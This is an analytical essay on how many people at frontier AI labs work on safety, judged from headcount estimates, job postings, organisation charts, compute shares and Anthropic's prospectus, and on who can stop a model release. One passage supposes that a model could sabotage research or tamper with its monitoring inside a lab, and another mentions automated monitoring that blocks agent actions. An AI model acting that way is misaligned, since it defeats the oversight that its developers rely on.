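According to Mentat, Olson found roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. She called her count "a rough estimate", and Mentat adds that she didn't disclose her method or define a safety role. Her figures for each lab aren't public. Mentat gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but it describes the xAI number as "reported", so one or both may not be hers.

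If both numbers belong to Olson's total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together would have about 170 safety staff (373 − 200 − 3). McAleese counts 80 for the same two labs, including Google DeepMind's governance staff. Olson's count would therefore be about twice McAleese's for those two labs but eight times his for OpenAI.

A difference in definition ought to affect the labs more evenly than that. Either McAleese was unusually far off about OpenAI, or Olson's total combines a broad count for OpenAI with narrower ones for its competitors. In the second case, the 3.4% would be an average of figures that aren't comparable, and the broader count would make OpenAI look better than Anthropic.

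Better evidence for the 200 came from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board who chairs its safety committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter described several groups:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team applies OpenAI's framework for severe risks.
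- The alignment team helps train models to "align with human values".
- The model policy team writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.
- Other teams carry out investigations.

Kolter was in a position to know the number, and as a witness he had good reason not to invent one. He also had good reason to count generously, because he was answering the charge that OpenAI had neglected safety. His figure of 200 is therefore unlikely to be too low for the groups he listed. It doesn't necessarily confirm Olson's figure, because she could also have got hers from OpenAI.

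### 650

There is much less evidence for the wiki's figure. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki used an AI model to check the entry against its cited source, and the model marked the claim "unverifiable". According to the source, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of its safety team, but about 1,000 employees in applied engineering, scaling and safety had received retention bonuses.

The failed check doesn't prove that 650 is wrong, since the number could have come from somewhere else, but it is hard to reconcile with the bonuses. If all 650 safety researchers had received one, only 350 people in applied engineering and scaling could have done so, at a company that was building products for hundreds of millions of users. The entry is also for safety researchers, who should be a smaller group than Kolter's 200. A total of 650 might be believable if it included everyone who deals with abuse, security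 or regulation.

Nobody should use the 650 without a better source.

### Seven kinds of safety staff

The other two figures could both be roughly right if they cover different jobs. Seven kinds of work could reasonably be called safety.

| Category | What the staff do | In McAleese's 15? | Among Kolter's groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Study how to make models pursue what people intend | Yes | Yes |
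| Interpretability | Work out which calculations in a network produce a behaviour | Yes | Not named |
| Evaluation | Test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | Unclear | Yes |
| Deployment safety | Build refusals, filters and monitoring for models in use | Probably not | Yes |
| Trust and safety | Deal with abuse, fraud and emergencies involving users | Probably not | Perhaps, under investigations |
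| Policy | Write rules for models, or study how to govern AI | No, but a separate table has 10 | Yes, for rules |
| Security | Stop people from stealing models or tampering with them | No | Not named |

Trust and safety is a branch of deployment safety, but it should have its own row because labs often put it in a different department. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* places the post in User Operations. The team handles urgent safety and regulatory cases around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping a single desk staffed takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even without allowing for holidays. Staffing a few such desks could take more people than McAleese found in all of OpenAI's safety research.

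Some of the people who do this work aren't employees. OpenAI has also advertised for a manager to improve the systems behind its human review of safety cases, responsible for "vendor performance", so outside companies presumably do some of the reviewing. A count of OpenAI's staff would leave them out, just as a count of the InstructGPT paper's authors leaves out the 40 or so contractors who ranked the model's answers.

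Policy covers two different jobs. Some staff decide how a model should answer questions about medicines, for example, which directly affects the product. Others write about international treaties and may never work on the product. Security is the hardest category to place. Protecting a model from theft is clearly safety work, because a thief could remove its safeguards, but the same department probably also does other work, such as replacing lost laptops.

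### How much of the gap definitions can explain

McAleese's 15 and Kolter's 200 are 185 people apart. McAleese's own governance table accounts for 10 of them, or 5% of the gap.

OpenAI's contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people a broader definition would add. The o1 credits list 70 people under safety, 14 of them under safety research. If those 14 did the kind of work McAleese counted, the other 56 did work he probably left out, such as preparedness evaluations and safety infrastructure. The GPT-4 credits list another 15 people under trust and safety, which has no heading in the o1 list. Adding these 15 and the governance staff to the 56 gives 81 people, or 44% of the gap.

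These lists are old, however, and OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees in May 2024 to about 4,500 in March 2026. To fill the rest of the gap, the group on the two lists would need to have grown from 71 people to 175, or about 2.5 times, while the company grew 4.5 times. Different definitions could therefore explain the whole difference without either man having made a large mistake.

The calculation is rough. It may count some of the 15 trust and safety staff twice, since they could also have worked on o1, and it misses people who were left off contributor lists because they were busy with other projects. Still, getting from 15 to 200 doesn't require extreme assumptions. Reaching 650 would take another 450 people, and neither the credits nor Kolter's testimony gives any indication of where they might be.

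### The case that safety is a small share

Even if the estimate of 200 is right, only about one in 22 OpenAI employees works on safety. The count may leave people out, but it would have to miss a great many to change that share substantially. For safety to take up a fifth of OpenAI's labour, 900 FTE would have to go to it. If the 200 worked only on safety, the other 4,300 employees, including those in sales and accounting, would have to spend an average of about 16% of their time on it to supply the remaining 700.

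The share of staff researching the long-term dangers that worried Kokotajlo is even smaller. Even if McAleese's estimate of 15 people is doubled to allow for an undercount, they make up 0.7% of the workforce.

OpenAI's hiring plans didn't suggest that this would change much. Tetley reported that the company intended to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most of the new employees working in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the researchers might work on safety, but the Financial Times didn't name safety among the priorities.

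When a reader compared the AI safety field unfavourably with the number of people working on climate change, McAleese replied that important problems have needed very different numbers of people, from about 400,000 for the Apollo programme to one for the law of universal gravitation. This is a fair reason not to treat a small percentage as proof that too few people work on safety. It is less reassuring for deployment safety, where much of the work is reading reports, running tests and answering urgent messages, which exceptional talent does not speed up.

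### Safety work inside other teams

The main objection to these counts is that they leave out people outside the safety teams, who do a good deal of safety work. An engineer in post-training may spend a month teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a product manager may delay a feature because teenagers could misuse it.

There is good evidence that labs spread safety work across teams and among people with other jobs. In the GPT-4 credits, most of the people listed for refusals or model safety also worked on reinforcement learning. Shah and Farquhar wrote that Google's work on severe risks had spread across a huge number of teams. At OpenAI, an advertisement for a safety programme manager describes launch reviews involving the research, engineering, integrity, product and strategy teams. Kolter also testified that other teams were doing some of the research of the disbanded Superalignment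 and AGI Readiness teams, according to The Verge Today. It isn't clear whether his figure of 200 includes the people doing that research.

Counting everyone involved can make this work seem larger than it is. If 300 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on launch reviews, a company can truthfully say that 300 more people work on safety, but they supply only 30 FTE. Adding those 30 FTE to OpenAI's 200 would raise the share from 4.4% to 5.1%. Even doubling the total to 400 FTE would raise it to only 8.9%.

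The objection also applies in reverse, because safety staff do product work. OpenAI's alignment team helps train the models that the company sells, as it did with InstructGPT. If the 200 spent a third of their time on improvements that OpenAI would have wanted anyway, they would supply only about 133 FTE of safety work. Whether to subtract that time is debatable, since a change that makes a model safer does no less for safety if it also makes the model more useful.

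The counts probably miss more of some kinds of safety work than others. Post-training engineers build refusals and filters as part of their normal jobs, because a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas would hurt the company's business. They are much less likely to do interpretability research, or to study how people could supervise systems that don't exist yet, unless somebody assigns them to it. The objection that the counts are too low is therefore strong for deployment safety staff and fairly weak for alignment researchers.

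People also disagree about whether an hour of safety work is worth the same wherever it is done. Later in 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became VP of Research and Safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. We can't judge from a count of staff hours whether early involvement or independence matters more at OpenAI.

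### What the labs would have to publish

The reorganisation also shows why a list of teams wouldn't be enough to estimate how many people work on safety. Once safety teams report to a head of research and safety, a count based on reporting lines could include everyone in the department or almost nobody. Labs would have to publish how much staff time goes to each type of work, regardless of team.

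To resolve the difference between 15 and 200, OpenAI would need to give separate figures for alignment research, interpretability, evaluation, deployment safety, and trust and safety. If 30 of the 200 worked on alignment research and interpretability, McAleese would have found half of the group he was looking for, a decent result for an outsider using public information. His method would have failed badly if the number were 120, because he would have found only an eighth of them.

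Settling the argument about other teams would also require an estimate of the FTE that staff outside the safety teams spend on safety, with post-training and launch reviews shown separately. This is the hardest figure to produce, because few researchers fill in timesheets and a manager's estimate could be too high. A lab could reduce the problem by surveying a sample of staff and publishing the questions.

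Estimates should list policy and security staff separately, so that readers can include or exclude them. They should also list contractors separately, because a lab that replaced 50 reviewers with an outside firm would otherwise seem to have cut its safety work.

### Why the total workforce is a poor denominator

Olson and Mentat divide the number of safety staff by the total number of employees, which journalists can usually find out roughly. But that total has been growing for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the models are. According to Epoch AI, sales and related jobs rose over about a year from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's vacancies and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's.

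If OpenAI grew to 8,000 employees and kept 200 safety staff, their share of its workforce would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. It would have to hire about 156 more safety staff to keep the share at 4.4%.

The total also covers different kinds of staff at different labs. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople, lawyers and support staff, but Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and many of the people who sell Gemini or deal with its misuse work elsewhere in the company. The 3.4% figure therefore combines two whole companies with part of a third.

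For alignment research, interpretability and evaluation, a better denominator would be the number of technical staff who build and study models. For illustration, if OpenAI had 1,500 of them and 100 worked in those three areas, the share would be 6.7%, and hiring salespeople wouldn't change it. For trust and safety, cases per reviewer would be more informative than any share of staff, because the workload grows with the number of users and the number of things they can do with the product.

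A company's total headcount is a rough guide to what it spends its payroll on. A lab with 3,000 people whose income depends on the next launch may also find it harder to postpone that launch, which is a reason to worry about safety staff being outnumbered. But total headcount doesn't measure how much safety research those staff do.

Counting publications instead of people has the same problem. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which would surprise most people who follow the two companies. A reader pointed out that Finke had missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on its separate alignment site. Others objected to the denominator, because Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work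 unrelated to Gemini, which makes its safety share look smaller, and because labs keep most of their research on improving frontier models private. By this measure, a lab could raise its safety share by publishing less of its other research.

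## March 2026: job postings, organisation charts and staff profiles

Labs rarely disclose how many people work on safety, but they advertise their open jobs. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Sales and related "go-to-market" jobs had grown into the largest category at Anthropic (31% of openings) and OpenAI (28%), while research made up 12% and 7% respectively.

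Some of the new sales jobs are for engineers. The share of openings for people who help customers start using AI rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI, so counting every vacancy with "engineer" in the title would overstate how many people a lab wants to hire to build or study models.

The number of research vacancies can grow even as their share of all vacancies falls. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip work were 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. If it had advertised 300 jobs a year earlier, 10% of them in research, its research vacancies would have grown from 30 to about 50 while their share fell from 10% to about 7%.

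Denain and Hutcheson didn't give a separate share for safety. They also warned that vacancies aren't staff and that one posting doesn't always mean one hire. Google DeepMind, for example, advertised for two engineers in a single posting to assess the risks of its most advanced models. Other postings aren't intended to lead to a hire at all. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, calls these "ghost postings" in its guide, *Methodologies*.

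Labs also differ in which work they hire for directly. xAI had 27 openings for human data work, such as labelling examples for training, while the other three had no dedicated jobs for labellers. Denain and Hutcheson note that other labs tend to outsource this work or advertise it less openly. Labs could easily do the same with content review or red-teaming, and one that used contractors for both would seem less interested in safety than one that hired its own staff.

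### Two equal teams with different vacancies

Two hypothetical labs, Aster and Birch, each have 60 safety staff and 300 vacancies. Aster wants to expand its safety team by half, so 30 of its vacancies (10%) are for safety. Birch did its hiring last year and hardly anyone has left, so it has three safety vacancies (1%). The two safety teams are the same size, but someone who looked only at the labs' careers pages might conclude that Aster cares ten times as much about safety.

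If both labs fill the vacancies they have posted and nobody leaves, Aster will have 90 safety staff and Birch 63.

Now suppose that Aster had 90 safety staff until last month, when 30 resigned, and it advertises the same 30 jobs to replace them. The careers page would look identical, so a reader could mistake replacement hiring for expansion. To tell the difference, they would need to know the team's size at two dates or how many people had left, and postings don't include either.

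### What 708 openings showed about OpenAI

The undated newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* went further than Denain and Hutcheson by drawing conclusions about safety. Its writer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sort vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic had the most safety openings, including engineering jobs on its Safeguards team, which builds protections into the company's products. OpenAI had an Alignment team that wasn't publicly hiring, and its safety vacancies were for traditional security work. The writer thought this corroborated earlier news that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

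We can infer little about a team from its lack of vacancies. According to the newsletter, OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven research vacancies, so at least three teams had none. If each vacancy was equally likely to be on any of the ten teams, the chance that a particular team had none would be 0.9⁷, or 48%.

Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI had given up on alignment research, in which case it would certainly have no alignment vacancies. Finding none should raise that estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.48), or about 34%, so the reader should still think that OpenAI probably hasn't given up. The calculation assumes that all the teams hire equally often. If the Alignment team was small or had low turnover, the lack of vacancies would mean even less.

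The newsletter's writer suggests three possible reasons for the shortage of research postings: the teams were full, OpenAI was hiring through private channels, or the research phase was over and it was time to sell products. He or she favours the last, because OpenAI had 31 openings in product engineering. But a company can build products and hire researchers privately at the same time. Private hiring is especially plausible for alignment, a small field in which managers probably know many of the candidates.

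Job postings also don't show internal transfers. This matters for the disbanded teams because OpenAI moved some of their members to other teams. Such transfers needn't be advertised publicly, so a careers page can't show whether the work continued.

The newsletter's categories make the comparison even harder. It counts alignment and interpretability jobs as research, but groups AI safety jobs with security engineering and trust and safety. If OpenAI had advertised ten alignment jobs, they would have raised its research share, not its safety share. Some jobs may also be misclassified. The newsletter describes Google DeepMind as the only lab with hardware openings, but cites OpenAI's search for camera and connectivity engineers when predicting that OpenAI will reveal a consumer device.

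By contrast, an undated list of 817 vacancies on OpenAI's careers page, evidently from 2026, includes three jobs in a department called Alignment, 12 in Safety Systems, and many more safety jobs in other departments.

| Openings included | Total | Share of 817 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | 0.4% |
| Alignment and Safety Systems | 15 | 1.8% |
| The above, plus Trust & Safety and Model Policy | 34 | 4.2% |
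| The above, plus jobs in other departments with "safety" or "preparedness" in the title | 44 | 5.4% |

The last row leaves out a safety engineer for robotics, whose job is presumably to stop robots from injuring people, but it includes a "Safety Transparency Editor", who would work in Marketing. Department names aren't much more reliable than job titles, since two of the 15 Trust & Safety vacancies are for support specialists in advertising. Interpretability has one opening in Alignment and another in Safety Systems.

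The alignment team had three vacancies, but neither that number nor zero would prove how well the team was doing. The number also depends heavily on when someone looks. On 12 May 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* under Research. It later stopped accepting applications, and the job isn't on the list of 817. Anyone relying on that list would have missed this team. OpenAI says the team develops ways to supervise and correct increasingly capable AI systems and has worked on monitoring the actions of its coding agent, Codex.

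### Duties and powers in safety advertisements

The text of a posting is often more useful than the number of postings. In December 2025, OpenAI was trying to hire a head of preparedness, one of the most senior safety jobs it has advertised. Fortune (2025) reported that the previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved the year before to a job related to AI reasoning.

OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* posting listed a salary of $555,000 plus equity. The hire would lead work under the Preparedness Framework, including tests for dangerous capabilities, threat models (accounts of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm) and safeguards. The job was in Safety Systems and came with a "small, high-impact team". Much of the work would involve coordinating people elsewhere in the company, so the team's size would be a poor guide to how much work OpenAI put into preparedness.

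The head of preparedness would make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", but wouldn't necessarily make those decisions. OpenAI didn't say who the person would report to, or what would happen if they considered a model too dangerous and the executives disagreed. The salary suggests that OpenAI thought the job was important, but it doesn't show whether the job included a veto.

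Less senior jobs on the same team seem to depend on persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, the Preparedness team sets targets for safeguards and works with other staff to meet them. The researcher would prepare for AI systems that speed up AI development and would have to "secure buy-in from other staff" when necessary. For *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI wanted a "thought partner" who could explain why and when expensive safeguards were worthwhile.

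These postings are good evidence of how the new staff would spend their days, but
 they are a poor guide to the limits of the whole team's power. Companies use wording like this to advertise all sorts of jobs. An engineer in charge of payments, for example, probably needs buy-in too. If safety staff at OpenAI do have a veto, it would more likely belong to a committee or a senior executive than to a newly hired researcher.

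Programme managers are closer to the launch process. The person hired through OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* posting would track risks, safeguards and "decision points" from early launch planning until after the release. OpenAI lists deployment decisions as part of Safety Systems' work, but doesn't say whether the department makes those decisions or only prepares them.

Anthropic's posting for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* contains more detail about procedure. The manager would track which obligations each model triggers under the policy, which is Anthropic's safety framework, collect the security and safeguards reviews before a launch, and take new versions of the policy through internal review and board approval. An outsider can learn from this that the board has to approve changes to the policy and that someone is responsible for noticing when a review is missing.

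The programme manager doesn't seem to make the final decision, because the job includes bringing in "policy owners" when one is needed. Anthropic wanted someone who could "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic" when launch dates and safety obligations conflict, but this wording leaves unclear which of the two usually takes priority.

Some postings do describe decision-making authority. Anthropic advertised for a head of policy design for societal harms who would be "the escalation point" for severe or ambiguous decisions about harm to consumers. That is real authority, though an executive might still be able to overrule the decisions. The job also concerns different risks from the catastrophic ones that OpenAI's Preparedness team works on.

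None of these postings names a manager, and neither does OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* or Google DeepMind's *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*, an advertisement for someone to act as a "bridge" between outside regulation and the internal safety teams. Readers can usually tell which department a job is in, but not who that department's head reports to.

### Counting people from their profiles

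Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn describe people who already have jobs, so they avoid the main problem with vacancies. McAleese used LinkedIn, among other sources, to estimate that OpenAI had 15 technical safety staff. But people write their own profiles and don't all describe their jobs in the same way.

Revelio Labs corrects for people who have no profile by giving extra weight to those who do. If 90% of American engineers have a profile, each counts as about 1.1 people, and if 25% of German nurses have one, each counts as four. This works for broad occupations because Revelio can compare its totals with government statistics, but there are no such statistics for alignment researchers.

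Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers, 45 of whom have profiles. Of those profiles, 25 mention safety and 20 give only the company's name and "Member of Technical Staff", a common title at AI labs. A search for safety staff finds 25 people, and a weight of 1.1 raises the estimate to about 28. This is still 44% too low, because most of the missing people have profiles that don't say what they work on.

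To deal with vague job titles, Revelio infers people's occupations from their skills, previous jobs and professional connections. This method can distinguish an associate at a bank from an associate at a law firm. It may be worse at distinguishing a researcher who makes a model more capable from one who studies whether it is deceptive, since both could have the same degree, programming skills and former colleagues.

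People are also slow to update their profiles, particularly when they have lost their jobs, so a count could still include members of a safety team months after the lab closed it. Revelio uses past delays to estimate recent arrivals and departures, but even if this works for a company of thousands, the estimates could be badly wrong for a team of 25. Revelio also includes subsidiaries in the parent company by default, so anyone studying Google DeepMind first has to separate it from the rest of Google.

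A profile doesn't usually name the person's manager. The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts, monitors LinkedIn and also lets employees and company representatives edit the charts. The charts can show reporting lines, but their accuracy depends on somebody entering them correctly and updating them after a reorganisation. The Org encourages readers to check the information with the company.

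### Organisation charts made by telephone

The Information's reporters "pick up the phone and ask the right questions" to make its organisation charts, rather than scraping websites or crowdsourcing, according to its founder, Jessica Lessin. The charts show an executive's direct reports and the people who report to them. Reporters sometimes also see a company's own chart. In 2024, The Information used Tesla's internal chart to report that Elon Musk had at least 35 direct reports.

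The Information's organisation charts are the only source in this section designed to show reporting lines and checked independently of the companies they describe. They cover about 3,000 executives and directors at nearly 70 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Only subscribers to the publication's professional service can see the charts in full, so a public argument about a lab's structure may depend on a document that most readers can't check.

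The Information's chart of Anthropic, last updated on 18 May 2026, names 64 people "with power" at a company of about 3,000. Twelve are directors or trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, leaving 52 others, or 1.7% of the staff. A chart like this is useful for finding out whether the head of a safety team reports to the chief executive, the head of research or somebody in product. It can't be used to count safety researchers, because nearly all of them would be too junior to appear.

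While preparing an organisation chart of Anthropic in 2023, The Information learned that the company had grown from 85 to 300 employees that year. Researchers can use a total like this to calculate the share of staff working on safety, but they need another source for the number of safety staff.

Organisation charts also go out of date. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI combined safety with research. A chart that was accurate in June would have been wrong about the company's top safety job a few weeks later.

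Another reporting line became public in August, when OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversaw this work. Jain presumably reported to Mia Glaese, the new vice president for research and safety, but the spokesperson didn't say so. The spokesperson also didn't say whether Jain or any of the three leaders could stop a launch.

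## February to November 2026: company disclosures and decisions about releases

By the autumn of 2026, outsiders had more evidence than job adverts and organisation charts. Anthropic had published an estimate of its computing power for safety research and filed a prospectus, and OpenAI had shelved a model after its safety tests. Decisions like OpenAI's are evidence about authority because they show what a company does when a test result and a release date conflict.

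### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The calculation excludes the chips that serve customers. According to IT之家, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it didn't count work that makes models both safer and more capable. The estimate also excludes computing power for safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content.

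Leaving out dual-purpose work could greatly lower the figure for safety's share of a lab's computing power. For example, a lab might have 1,000 chips for research and development, and use 60 for safety research and 100 for post-training that teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. Safety's share would be 6% if none of that post-training counts as safety work, 11% if half does and 16% if all does.

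Westover and Sheffield, whose classification leans the same way, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They therefore need a definition that still works when a company relabels its projects to get round the limit. They can also ignore work that needs very little computing power, but anyone measuring safety work has to count it, because much safety work needs very little.

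Anthropic also gave a higher figure of about 12% for safety's share of the research and development it carries out with AI. If both figures describe the same pool of computing power, 6 of every 100 units went to safety. The AI-based part can contain at most those 6 units of safety work, and 6 is 12% of 50, so that part can't be larger than 50 units. Safety's share of the rest must be below 6%, perhaps because that is where the large training runs are.

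One week is a short sample for a lab whose training runs can last for months. If safety researchers used 60 chips every week, while other research used 940 during a large training run and 540 afterwards, safety's share would rise from 6% to 10% when the run ended, with no change in the safety work. A burst of testing before a launch could also raise the share. Weekly figures for a whole year would show whether that July week was typical.

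The 6% also can't be compared directly with the 20% that OpenAI promised for Superalignment in 2023. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had secured by then, for one research problem, over four years. Anthropic measured the share of one week's research and development computing power that went to safety research in general. The lower percentage could easily be more computing power. For example, if a lab had 100 units in 2023 and has 1,000 now, half of them for research and development, 20% of the old total is 20 units and 6% of the current research and development portion is 30.

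Readers had to take the figure on trust when Anthropic published it. Anthropic said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they could monitor such figures and report incidents. Lifland argues that auditors need to know how a company uses its computing power even when they are enforcing rules about something else, because the company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips. A lab could similarly inflate its safety percentage by running some of its training on chips that it left out of the total.

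A count of safety staff would miss nearly all of Anthropic's monitoring, because it is automated. In August, the company's AI agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority went to people. If each of those took two hours to review, two or three employees could review them all.

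### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the registration statement. The Information had reported about 3,000 in May, so the workforce seems to have grown by roughly three quarters in four and a half months. The 40 technical safety staff that McAleese estimated at Anthropic would be 1.3% of the workforce in May and 0.8% in September, even if nobody had left.

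The filing also reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, which gives an idea of what safety staff cost. Even if Anthropic had employed 3,000 people throughout, it would have spent about $1 million on each in those six months. Fifty more safety researchers at that price would cost about $105 million a year, or 0.3% of revenue at the first half's rate. If Anthropic's safety teams are too small, money is probably not the main reason. Suitable candidates may be hard to find, or the company may prefer its hiring managers to spend their time on something else.

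Once a registration statement takes effect, investors can sue over an important falsehood or omission, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented its headcount or misdescribed who can vote for its directors.

But the Securities and Exchange Commission has not certified those facts. Anthropic states on the cover of the prospectus that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that the information is incomplete and may change. Liability for an error also depends on whether the fact would matter to investors, and the number of interpretability researchers, unlike revenue, might not.

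Liability also affects what companies disclose. Having warned investors about a danger helps a company in court if the danger materialises, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A long list of AI risks in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the executives worry about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the original filing included too little, mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

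Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, a week after the original statement. The amendment added text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Later that week, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quoted Anthropic as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

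The threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to another cause, such as more chips. METR had investigated the question with deep access to Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, and concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

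The phrase "may imminently" is lawyerly, and it suits Anthropic whether it crosses the threshold next week or next year. But it showed outsiders that someone at the company had to decide when the threshold had been reached. A safety team that writes a threshold has much less power if someone else makes that decision.

### Who controls Anthropic

The registration statement is most informative about the people at the top. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, and the co-founders' company will normally choose the rest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train and release Claude. Under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If they objected to a release, they could advise against it or replace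 the directors, but they couldn't cancel it themselves.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October carried by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher. That has some advantages, since the head of a drug company is used to holding back products until trials are finished. But they must rely on Anthropic's staff to explain test results, and perhaps to inform them of the results in the first place.

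Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Employees will receive a special class of shares with votes on a limited set of matters. Safety researchers will hold the same shares as staff in sales and engineering, so the votes give some power to employees as a whole but none specifically to safety staff.

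A few people with a background in safety do have formal power, because they co-founded Anthropic. Jack Clark, who led the ethics analysis for GPT-3, and Christopher Olah, who is best known for interpretability research, are among the seven members of the co-founders' company, so they share in its votes. Someone hired to take over Olah's research would not get a vote.

### Who decides under the safety frameworks

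A lab's safety framework is the natural place to look for who can stop a release. The versions that three labs published in 2025 assigned this authority in different ways.

| Framework | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Can reverse the decision |
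| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Internal teams, with some outside advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision, as does the trust |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Staff who prepare a safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Not specified |

At OpenAI, safety specialists advise and an executive decides, which is why the Future of Life Institute complained that leaders could override the Safety Advisory Group. Depending on how often chief executives go against its advice, the group could have anything from very little influence to something close to a veto. The framework would be worded the same way in either case, so a record of past recommendations and decisions would be much more informative.

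Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the decision with the chief executive. The officer could block a release if both had to agree, but was only an adviser if the chief executive could settle a disagreement. Google DeepMind's framework was less specific, because it listed several councils only as examples of bodies that might review a response to a dangerous capability.

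These arrangements can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) introduced versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of its policy within ten weeks, the last on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists changes to the governance and review of risk reports among the recent revisions. Anyone who quotes the policy on who makes decisions should therefore give the version number. According to the job posting for a programme manager, the board has to approve new versions. But a policy that the company can revise every few weeks is a fairly loose constraint on it, although some of the revisions may have made the policy stricter.

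The risk report also describes a review before Anthropic's own staff start using a model. That review could matter more than the one before a public launch, because a model could sabotage research or tamper with its monitoring inside the company months before any customer sees it. A safety team that could veto only public releases would be too late to prevent this.

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of the framework and protecting the people who report them. This gives some power to junior researchers who have no say over releases, because they can file a complaint if executives ignore the rules. How much power they have depends on who hears the complaint and how the last person who complained was treated.

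### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the developer follows its procedures, and how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

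None of this requires companies to give safety staff a veto. A company could comply with SB 53 by writing that its chief executive makes every decision after reading a memo. The law mainly makes that description enforceable, since California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Rijo reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

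The EU's Code of Practice is more specific, separating four responsibilities: overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and independently checking that it works. It suggests that a board committee oversee the risks and gives examples of executives who could take on the other responsibilities. A lab that described all four in detail would reveal much of the organisation chart that outsiders are trying to reconstruct.

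But the labs that sign the code give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only if doing so would help reduce the risks. The Office's staff may therefore know who can stop a launch at OpenAI, while researchers are still trying to infer it from job postings.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

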